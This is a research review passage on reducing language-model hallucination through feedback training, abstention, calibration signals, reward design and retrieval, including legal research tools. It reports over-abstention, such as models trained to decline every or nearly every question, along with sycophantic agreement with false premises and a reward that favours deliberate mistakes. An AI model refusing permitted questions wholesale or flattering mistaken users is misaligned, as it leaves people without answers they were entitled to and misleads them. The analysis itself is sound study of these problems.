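The controlled experiments are more useful for deciding whether feedback helps with arbitrary facts. PopQA consists mostly of arbitrary facts, while GPQA requires more scientific reasoning. From the rates that Chen, Asai and colleagues report, we can work out what happened to every response by Qwen3-8B when it was free to decline:

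| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 18% | 49% | 44% |
| Wrong | 71% | 27% | 50% | 28% |
| Declined | 8% | 55% | 1% | 28% |

The error rate fell by 44 percentage points on PopQA and by 22 on GPQA. (The paper's abstract reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers", but these are percentage-point drops, and the relative reductions are about 62% and 43%.) So the gains extended beyond misconceptions and poor reasoning to arbitrary facts, where they were larger.

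The model made fewer errors because it declined more questions, not because training taught it those facts. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, its accuracy was almost the same as before training, 20.6% against 20.2% on PopQA and 48.8% against 48.2% on GPQA. It tended to decline questions it would have got wrong, since the share of its PopQA answers that were correct rose from 22% to 40%. But its coverage fell from about 92% to 45%, and it gave slightly fewer correct answers.

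The Meta results suggest that feedback can also help a model express more of what it knows, since the number of supported claims increased. But that model had learned to reason before answering, and it had some freedom to choose easier claims, which a short question about one fact does not allow.

It is less clear how much these gains have to do with the theorem. The answers to PopQA questions come from a public database, and the biographies are of people with Wikipedia pages, so most of these facts probably appear in the training corpus, many of them more than once. An 8-billion-parameter model fails to retain many of them. Its errors on these facts come largely from limited capacity, and the singleton rate would not have forced a larger model to make them. Neither team estimated the singleton rate or the theorem's miscalibration before and after training.

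The theorem mainly concerns facts that appear once or never in the corpus, and these are also the hardest to check automatically. The reward used by Chen, Asai and colleagues penalises only contradictions with the documents it finds. If no document gives a stranger's birthday, an invented date contradicts nothing and gets the full reward. The team removed training questions with fewer than three documents, which avoids this problem during training but also means that the model is trained only on well-documented subjects. VeriScore gives no credit for unsupported claims, so it would penalise the invented date, but it would also penalise a true date that nobody had published.

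To reduce hallucination about undocumented facts, a model has to generalise from documented facts it does not know to facts that nobody could look up. The results of Shi and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, because models that learned to decline unanswerable mathematics problems also declined unanswerable questions on other subjects. However, one of those models declined 99% of the questions in a test with no answerable ones, so it may simply have learned to decline too often.

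## How much abstention reduces hallucination

Much of the drop in errors from feedback training came from models declining more questions. Whether this is worth the lost correct answers depends on which questions they decline. Suppose a model would answer 40 of 100 questions correctly and 60 wrongly. If it declines half of the 100 at random, it makes on average 30 fewer errors but also gives 20 fewer correct answers, and 60% of its remaining answers are still wrong. To do better, it needs some way to tell which questions it can answer.

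### Signals of what a model knows

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) provided much of the early evidence that language models have such a signal. In one method, a model writes an answer, then reads the question and answer together and judges whether the answer is true. The probability it gives to "True" is called P(True). In the other, the researchers trained a model to predict whether it knows the answer to a question before it has proposed one. Both methods worked fairly well for large models, although the second was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

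In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested P(True) on the open model Qwen3-14B, using short factual questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher P(True) than a randomly chosen incorrect one 78% of the time on TriviaQA and 65% of the time on NQ-Open, compared with 50% expected by chance.

P(True) was much less reliable as a probability. Its mean squared error on TriviaQA was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time. After Terven and colleagues fitted a simple correction on 500 further questions, the error fell to 0.19. The correction did not change the ranking of the answers. A developer who wants a model to answer only when it is 80% sure therefore needs labelled examples to learn which raw score corresponds to 80%.

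### How models come to answer anyway

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters for the decision to answer or abstain. They mixed answerable questions with three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions for which the benchmark's designers had removed a supporting document.

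Before writing its first token, a model assigns a score to every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and the margin's sign matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases.

Averaged over models and datasets, a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

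To find which parts of the network promote answering or abstention, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them. A component counts as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open, and as promoting an answer if its gate stayed open under pressure to close. Between 2% and 12% of components fell into one of these groups, with a median of 5.2%. The components that promote abstention tended to act later in the network than those that promote an answer, and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

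Strengthening the abstention components mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the components' output by up to three, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but declined 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%. A small classifier that read each component's contribution separately reduced the share of answerable questions declined to 12.7% and made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models alone. The models evidently contained information about answerability that they did not use well.

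The division into two opposing groups is probably too simple, though. Removing the components that promote an answer unexpectedly made the models answer more often. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that those components help the model tell the two kinds of question apart.

Their study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. A question about a stranger's birthday is answerable if somebody has recorded the date, even if the model has never seen it, so the results are only indirect evidence about arbitrary facts.

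### The price of fewer errors

Two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared on SimpleQA in September 2025 show why ordinary test scores hide the value of abstention. Per 100 questions, the cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 22 right answers and 26 wrong ones, while the older o4-mini gave 24 right and 75 wrong. The table shows how many points each model would earn per 100 questions if a correct answer earns one point and an abstention none.

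| Points deducted for each error | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher only if the penalty for an error is below 2/49, or about 0.04 points. But at a penalty of 1, both models score lower than a model that never answers. A model scores higher than one that never answers only if the share of its answers that are correct is above the confidence threshold that the penalty implies. That share is 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini, so someone who would rather have no answer than one with an even chance of being wrong would do better without either model on these questions.

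These two models differ in more than their willingness to abstain. A cleaner comparison is the test mentioned earlier, in which Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini with and without an instruction to guess:

| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about guessing | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

By declining to answer, the model avoided about 56 errors per 100 questions and missed about 6 correct answers. When told to guess, it answered more questions, but only about 9% of the extra answers were correct. The same instruction hardly affected o4-mini, which declined 2.6% of questions without it and 0.4% with it. When both models guessed, the newer one was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%), so its accuracy was lower in the ordinary test because it declined more questions.

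Coverage can also vary considerably between runs of the same test. The newer model declined to answer 52% of SimpleQA questions in OpenAI's 2025 figures and 63% in the rerun, possibly because the settings differed.

### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

The main experiment in the *Nature* article used four much stronger models. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, designed SimpleQA to grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, hoping it would show whether models "know what they know". In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under five conditions. In one, the model saw only the question. In the other four, they also told the model how much credit an abstention would earn: none (with an instruction to make a best guess), 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer. These credits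 are equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for an error.

OpenAI's guide to its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, describes the rest of the procedure. Each model answered every question twice in each condition, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Where the prompt did not state the rule, the researchers could collect one set of answers and rescore it at every penalty, because the answers could not depend on a penalty the model didn't know about. The whole experiment cost $2,778.56. (The guide lists GPT-5.2 where the article lists GPT-5.)

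Kalai and colleagues also applied the consistency check described earlier, which replaces an answer with an abstention if the model's two attempts disagree. Their published scores imply the following rates before and after the check for prompts with no stated rule. Each rate may be off by about a point because the article rounds its scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong share of answers given |
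|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. It removed about two errors for each correct answer lost with Gemini 3 Pro, and about four with GPT-5. Claude already declined a third of the questions without the check, perhaps including many on which its two attempts would have disagreed.

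This method, which compares two answers to the same question, should work well for arbitrary facts that a model has no information about. If a model picks a stranger's birthday at random from 365 dates, with each date equally likely, its two answers will agree only about once in 365 questions. The check fails if the model keeps giving the same wrong date, for instance because it confuses two people with similar names. It also takes more computation, since the system has to produce and compare two answers for every question.

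Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour even without the check. Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, models declined more questions as the credit for abstaining rose. But when the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. A model that answered only when it was at least 90% likely to be right would have scored above zero at the higher penalty. These models must therefore have overestimated their chances of being right or failed to follow the rule.

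The check improved the scores at these penalties too. But if the answers given without a stated rule were rescored with a three-point penalty for each error, Gemini 3 Pro would score about 34 points per 100 questions after the check, GPT-5 about zero, and the other two models below zero. With a nine-point penalty, all four would score below zero. Comparing two attempts is therefore not enough for a user who needs 90% reliability on questions this hard.

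Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best. Some answers marked wrong may also be correct. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* describes a 1,000-question version of the benchmark that addresses incorrect labels, repeated questions and an uneven spread of topics in the original. Wrong labels matter most when the penalty for errors is high, because a few points of apparent error can then turn a good score into a bad one.

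### AA-Omniscience and its denominator

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes two measures from its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The Omniscience Index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1. When the company introduced the benchmark in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest index, at 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. All the others gave at least as many wrong answers as correct ones. (Anthropic has released several newer Opus models since.)

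The second measure is the hallucination rate, which, as noted earlier, leaves fully correct answers out of the denominator. Applying the formula to the SimpleQA results above shows how differently it can rank models:

| Model | Error rate over all questions | AA-Omniscience formula, no check | AA-Omniscience formula, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 97% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 86% | 24% |
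| Grok 4 | 47% | 92% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 48% | 30% |

Without the check, Gemini 3 Pro gave false answers least often of the four models. It still had the highest hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience formula, because when it didn't give the correct answer, it almost always gave a false one instead of abstaining.

The formula is useful here because it isolates the cases the theorem is about, those in which a model lacks the answer. However, a model that knows 99 answers out of 100 and guesses wrong on the last has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. Interpreting the rate therefore also requires accuracy or the index, which gives no credit for blanket refusal.

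### Training with a reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to abstain, whereas the consistency check leaves the model unchanged. They used reinforcement learning with three rewards: 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer, and an amount *r*, which they varied, for "I don't know". Answering therefore earns more on average than abstaining if the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. Each cell of the table shows the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined. The questions were multiple-choice, from medical entrance exams, with four answers and a fifth option to abstain.

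| Reward for abstaining | Answer if confidence is above | Qwen-3-4B | Granite-3.3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65 / 27 / 7 | 45 / 49 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 61 / 39 / 0 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60 / 33 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 56 / 27 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48 / 10 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

With a reward of −0.5, abstaining is worth no more than a random guess among four options, and both models stopped abstaining. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen made 17 fewer errors per 100 questions but also gave 17 fewer correct answers, so about half of the answers it learned to withhold would have been right. Of the answers it still gave, 82% were correct, compared with 71% before training. But if a correct answer counts as +1, an error as −1 and an abstention as 0, the model was no more useful after training than before.

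Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, but these figures are less favourable. Their own comparison starts from a version of the test with no abstention option, in which Qwen got 32.5% wrong, so part of the drop to 10.3% came from adding the option. They also tested the models on only about 100 questions, so each rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

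Reinforcement learning alone did not teach Granite to abstain on open-ended mathematics problems. The model almost never wrote "I don't know", so there were almost no abstentions to reward. It still learned to solve more problems, which raised its accuracy from 46% to 66% and cut its error rate from 54% to 34%. Mathematics is full of systematic facts, so training can replace errors with correct answers. To get the model to abstain, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in which they had changed a random 30% of the answers to "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it then declined 39% of the problems, got 26% wrong and answered only 35% correctly.

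### Training the model or selecting its answers

Terven and colleagues identify a related mathematical problem with the reward. They give a correct answer a reward of 1 − *t*, an error −*t* and an abstention 0, where *t* is the confidence threshold stated in the prompt. If every response to a question is an answer, raising *t* lowers all the rewards equally, so each reward's difference from the average stays the same. The model therefore learns from the penalty for errors only when its responses to a question happen to include both answers and abstentions.

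They trained Qwen3-14B on 504 TriviaQA questions, using four versions of this reinforcement learning and three random starting points for each. They also tried leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. They trained the selector on 8,000 of the model's answers to 2,000 questions, with each answer labelled right or wrong. Its only inputs were the question and the proposed answer. The table gives correct and wrong answers per 100 questions, calculated from the published coverage and error rates and averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

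| Method | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: wrong | NQ-Open: correct | NQ-Open: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, highest-scoring version | 21.5 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Original model, filtered by corrected P(True) | 15.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Original model, filtered by the learned selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

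Reinforcement learning removed 28 errors per 100 TriviaQA questions, but also 24 correct answers. Terven and colleagues describe their reinforcement-learning results as inconclusive, by which they mean that the differences between the four versions varied too much from one starting point to another. In their earlier experiments, when the scoring deducted points for errors, versions trained with penalties for errors scored much higher on both datasets than versions rewarded only for correct answers, so the evidence that penalties matter is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of applying them.

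The selector had the best results on TriviaQA. Terven and colleagues emphasise that it cut the share of shown answers that were wrong to 14.5%, from 23.0% with the P(True) filter. But per 100 questions, the two methods showed almost the same number of wrong answers, and the improvement came from the selector showing 11 more correct ones. A better signal can therefore be useful even if it removes no further errors. The selector's three training runs took under two hours in total, compared with nearly 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

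The absolute error rates in this study are too high, because the automatic grading accepted only exact matches with a list of answers. A human reviewer working with ChatGPT checked 150 responses and judged that 40 of the 62 marked wrong were correct. The sample was not representative, and the selector kept its advantage on TriviaQA after the corrections. But a selector trained on labels from this grading will learn to withhold some correct answers that are worded unusually.

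### Rewards for stated confidence

Another approach is to train a model to say how confident it is and leave the decision to the user or developer. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between *q* and that result. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

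*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

The average score is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*². The model therefore does best to state its confidence honestly and, since *p*² rises with *p*, to give the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating that confidence scores 0.09 on average and claiming certainty scores −0.40. For a guess at a stranger's birthday, an honest statement scores almost 0 on average and a claim of certainty almost −1.

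Some other rewards that appear to encourage honesty fail the second test. If we replace the squared difference with the logarithmic penalty common in machine learning, an answer with an even chance of being right earns at most about −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong earns 0 if the model reports zero confidence in it. The reward therefore favors a deliberate mistake over a reasonable guess.

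Damani and colleagues reported much better calibration than with ordinary reinforcement learning and no loss of accuracy, including on tasks outside the training data. The method does not remove wrong answers by itself. A system still has to withhold answers when the model's stated confidence is below some threshold, or users have to take that confidence into account. But the same trained model can serve both someone who wants a best guess and someone who needs to be 90% sure.

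### Declining too much, and new subjects

Any of these methods can produce a model that abstains far too often. Granite learned to decline every medical question because declining earned a reward of 0.3, whereas answering them all would have earned about −0.06 per question, with slightly less than half of the answers correct. At a threshold of 85%, the P(True) filter of Terven and colleagues let through answers to only two of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Both were correct, so its error rate was zero. Before any intervention, the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied declined about a third of answerable questions and answered more than a quarter of unanswerable ones.

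A threshold that works on one subject may not work on another, which is a harder problem. Terven and colleagues fitted all their corrections on TriviaQA and applied them unchanged to NQ-Open. The table shows how often the selector's answers were right when its estimate of their probability was above each threshold.

| Estimated probability above | Right on TriviaQA | Right on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
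| 65% | 84% | 54% |
| 85% | 89% | 66% |

The selector met its target at both thresholds on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open it missed by 11 and 19 percentage points, and declining every question would have scored better. With the grading partly corrected, its score was close to that of declining every question, but not clearly above it. The selector's ranking of answers transferred to NQ-Open better than its probabilities did. It ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 65% for P(True). A developer could therefore probably reuse the selector on a new subject, but would need labelled examples from that subject to reset the threshold.

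Nguyen and colleagues had more success when they applied their classifier, without further training, to two new sets of questions. They also extended the test to two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The classifier improved on the models' own decisions in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was 6.9 percentage points, a little over half the gain on familiar datasets. Deciding whether a question has an answer may be a more general skill than judging whether a particular answer is right.

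Abstention is probably hardest for arbitrary facts that the model has only partly learned. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A model with no ability in Māori can decline, while one with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Similarly, a model may easily decline a question about a name absent from its training data, but find it much harder to judge whether it has retained a birthday that appeared there once. None of these experiments sorted questions by how often the facts appeared in the training data, so it remains unclear how well abstention works for facts that appeared only once.

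## How much retrieval reduces hallucination

A model that declines a question avoids an error, but the user still has no answer. If somebody has written the answer down, a search could find it. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, the models gave three different titles and dated the work to 2002, 2005 and 2007. All the titles and years were wrong. Kalai finished the dissertation, *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, in 2001, and a library catalogue would presumably have provided the correct title and year.

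### From question to answer

A system with retrieval typically works in four steps:

1. It turns the user's question into a query, which may be a set of keywords or an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
2. It searches a collection of documents for the closest matches to the query.
3. It selects the passages to put in the model's prompt.
4. The model reads the question and the passages and writes an answer.

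Each step can introduce an error. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested commercial AI tools for legal research and found errors that seem to fit each step. Asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, one tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, apparently because it had not identified negligence as the underlying issue. A search for the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, returned a source on "moral turpitude", a different concept. Another tool, asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, cited a case about tax court deadlines, possibly because the excerpt it received left out key information. In another case, a tool retrieved the right passage but attributed a company's statement about its own policy to the court.

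### Why a supplied text changes the problem

Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors about a text it has been given. If a program can check an answer against the text, it can discard answers the text does not support. It cannot check a stranger's birthday this way if the only available text is a corpus that never mentions it.

The Is-It-Valid inequality leads to the same conclusion. Its error floor is close to 1 for birthdays missing from the corpus, but if the prompt contains a reliable document with the date, a model that can read it can tell the correct date from the wrong ones, and the floor disappears. Suppose the corpus lacks the answers to 20% of questions and a search supplies three-quarters of them. By this reasoning, the floor for a calibrated model falls from about 20% to about 5%. The model can remain calibrated because the added information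 is what reduces its errors.

However, agreement with a text is not the same as truth. An answer can match the text and be false, or be true without any support from it:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied text supports the answer | The model reports a good source correctly | The model repeats a false or outdated source |
| The supplied text does not support the answer | The model is right from memory or by luck | The model misreads the text or invents something |

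A check against the text can catch the false answers in the bottom row, but it also rejects the true ones there and misses every false answer in the top row. Kalai and Vempala show only that errors against a text are avoidable, and they cite studies in which models added facts to summaries despite instructions to use only the source.

### What search leaves in place

Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination but deny that it is a cure. One reason is that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search fails.

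A search also may not help when the model already has the information but handles it badly. The question about how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" contains everything needed to answer it. A retrieved document can also turn a factual question into a counting question. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025), Rashtchian and Juan of Google give the example of how many food allergens require labelling in the United States. The supporting document is a Wikipedia article that lists them in a table, so the model still has to count the entries. The answer has been nine since sesame was added in 2023, so a model that counts correctly could still give the wrong answer if it retrieves an older page.

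An invented example shows how the remaining errors might add up over 100 questions:

| What the search returns | Questions | Errors if the model always answers | Errors if it abstains when the text does not settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct source | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| A false or outdated source | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nothing that settles the question | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 22 | 9 |

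Abstention removes most of the errors here, but not those in which the model misreads a correct source or trusts a false one. Better search would reduce failed searches, and a better reader would reduce the four errors in the first row. How much each improvement would help depends on the actual proportions, which vary widely between systems.

### The same models with and without documents

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how documents change a model's behaviour. They used 452 questions from FreshQA, which covers facts that change over time, and 500 each from Musique-Ans and HotPotQA, where many questions require combining several facts. Each model received up to 6,000 tokens of retrieved text and wrote out its reasoning before answering. A language model classified each response as a correct answer, a hallucination or an abstention.

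The documents improved overall performance, but they also made the models decline fewer questions:

| Model | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Correct answers did not replace all of the lost abstentions. Joren and colleagues found that the models often answered wrongly when they should have abstained, and they suggest that having any context may make a model more confident. The size of the drop in abstentions is also hard to interpret. Gemini 1.5 Pro surely knew some of the answers, so its 100% abstention rate without documents probably reflects how it responded to the prompt more than what it knew. GPT-4o was more willing to answer from memory, and its abstention rate changed by only about three percentage points.

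These were leading models in 2024, but their developers have replaced them several times since, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current assistant with web search makes mistakes. The experiment is more useful for showing that documents can raise a model's accuracy and still make it less likely to abstain.

### When the text does not settle the question

A document can be relevant to a question without answering it. Rashtchian and Juan give the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that says the room was at CERN answers the question. A passage explaining that the error can result from a mistyped address or a deleted page is highly relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

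Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it resolves any ambiguity and contains enough information to support a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The supported answer does not have to be true, so people can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer, but a context with false information, such as a wrong date, can still count as sufficient.

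The researchers classified contexts automatically by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example. On 115 difficult cases that people had labelled, it agreed with them 93% of the time. Checking whether the text contained the correct answer agreed 81% of the time, but that method requires knowing the answer, which isn't possible when a real user asks a question.

By this measure, 55.4% of the Musique-Ans questions had insufficient context, although the benchmark supplies its own passages. Three patterns emerged when Joren and colleagues separated the questions by sufficiency:

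- With sufficient context, the larger models usually answered correctly, but when they failed they tended to give a wrong answer and not to abstain.
- With insufficient context, all the models abstained more, but they still hallucinated in many cases.
- The leading models nevertheless gave correct answers to between 35% and 62% of questions with insufficient context.

The smaller open models did worse. Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The second figure covers only questions whose context was insufficient, which may be harder than the rest, so we can't conclude that adding a bad document increased errors more than sixfold on the same questions. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that some of Gemma's wrong answers replaced abstentions.

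The correct answers with insufficient context have several explanations. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had an even chance of being right. In other cases the model could answer without the text, or by combining part of it with something learned in training. For example, a passage might list the actresses in a film without saying which of them appeared in a particular television series, and the model could supply that fact. Sometimes the classifier labeled the context insufficient when it was sufficient.

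A model that always abstained when the context was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. Suppose 50 of 100 questions have insufficient context and the model answers 35% of those correctly. Abstaining on all 50 would lose 17 or 18 correct answers and prevent at most 32 or 33 errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the penalty for an error.

Joren and colleagues instead used a simple statistical model to predict hallucination from the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate of its confidence. The system withheld an answer when the predicted risk was too high. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of the system's answers that were correct by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on HotPotQA when the system answered few questions, but the label did not help Gemma on Musique-Ans. Developers can choose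 how cautious the system should be by setting the risk threshold, and they can use the method with proprietary models because it leaves the model unchanged.

Training was less successful. The researchers fine-tuned open models on examples in which they had replaced some answers with "I don't know". This often increased correct answers, though some versions of the training increased abstention and reduced correct answers. The trained models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

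### Legal research tools

Legal research seems well suited to retrieval, because publishers hold large databases of the cases and statutes that lawyers need. LexisNexis advertised that its Lexis+ AI gives "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in its tool.

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested these claims with 202 questions that they had publicly registered beforehand. Of these, 80 were general legal questions, 70 were about particular places or recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 were based on a false premise. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the responses by hand. Another grader independently scored a sample of 48 responses and agreed with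 the original grades 85.4% of the time.

A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. This definition is broader than most in the debate because it includes true statements with misleading citations. Incomplete responses were refusals or correct answers without citations. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

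| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

With 202 questions, each hallucination rate has a margin of error of about five to seven percentage points. The results clearly contradict the claim that hallucination had almost disappeared.

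Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often over all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI answered far fewer of them, so a larger share of its answers contained hallucinations. It searches only Thomson Reuters' roughly 90,000 articles about legal practice, not the full body of case law. Limiting a system to a small set of trusted documents can therefore lead to many refusals without making its remaining answers reliable.

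Magesh and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without retrieval. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives its hallucination rate as 43% and describes the legal tools as substantially better, which is true of the rates over all questions. But Magesh and colleagues found that when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI gave a direct response, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

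Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so the difference between GPT-4's hallucination rate of 43% and Westlaw's 33% comes closest to showing what retrieval added to a single model. The comparison is imperfect. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have encouraged it to invent citations. Westlaw's answers were also long, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers have more chances to include an error, and one error is enough for the whole response to count as hallucinated.

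Magesh and colleagues asked deliberately hard questions and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday legal work. LexisNexis also released a second version of its tool after the test. The peer-reviewed version of *Hallucination-Free* (2025) reports the same rates from the 2024 test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading them with caution because they seem to come from older products. The rates disprove what the companies said at the time, but they do not show how reliable the tools are now.

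### Missing, false and misreported sources

Because the legal tools list the documents they retrieve, Magesh and colleagues could often work out why a response was wrong. They looked for failures to find the relevant source, reliance on a source that did not apply, errors in reasoning about the text, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken. Multiplying the share of hallucinations with each cause by each tool's hallucination rate gives the approximate number per 100 questions:

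| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant source not found | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Source did not apply | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Error in reasoning | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| Agreement with a false premise | 1 | 0 | under 1 |

The columns can add up to more than the hallucination rate because one response may have several causes. The numbers are small and the researchers had to infer what happened inside closed systems, so differences of one or two points mean little. The two largest tools had about the same number of problems with finding and choosing sources. Westlaw's higher hallucination rate came almost entirely from errors in reasoning, so better search would have done little to close the gap.

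If a search misses the relevant source, the model may answer from a document that merely resembles it, as with "moral turpitude". Abstention would prevent such errors if the system detects that the document does not answer the question.

Sources that do not apply are harder to detect, because the answer may report them accurately. Lexis+ AI described a 2022 Missouri law against sleeping on state land without mentioning that the court in the case it cited had struck the law down. In a trial question before the main test, it also relied on a case that described the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had already overruled. A program that checks only whether the cited text contains the statement could approve such an answer. To catch the mistake, it would also need to check which courts have authority over others and what later courts decided.

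Kalai and Vempala's argument applies most directly to misreporting a correct source, since a careful reader can detect that error from the text alone. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Supreme Court had counted collateral as a return of part of a fraudulent loan, when the cited decision held the opposite. It also wrote that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. Catching such mistakes would require enough legal understanding to tell a court's decision from the arguments it discusses.

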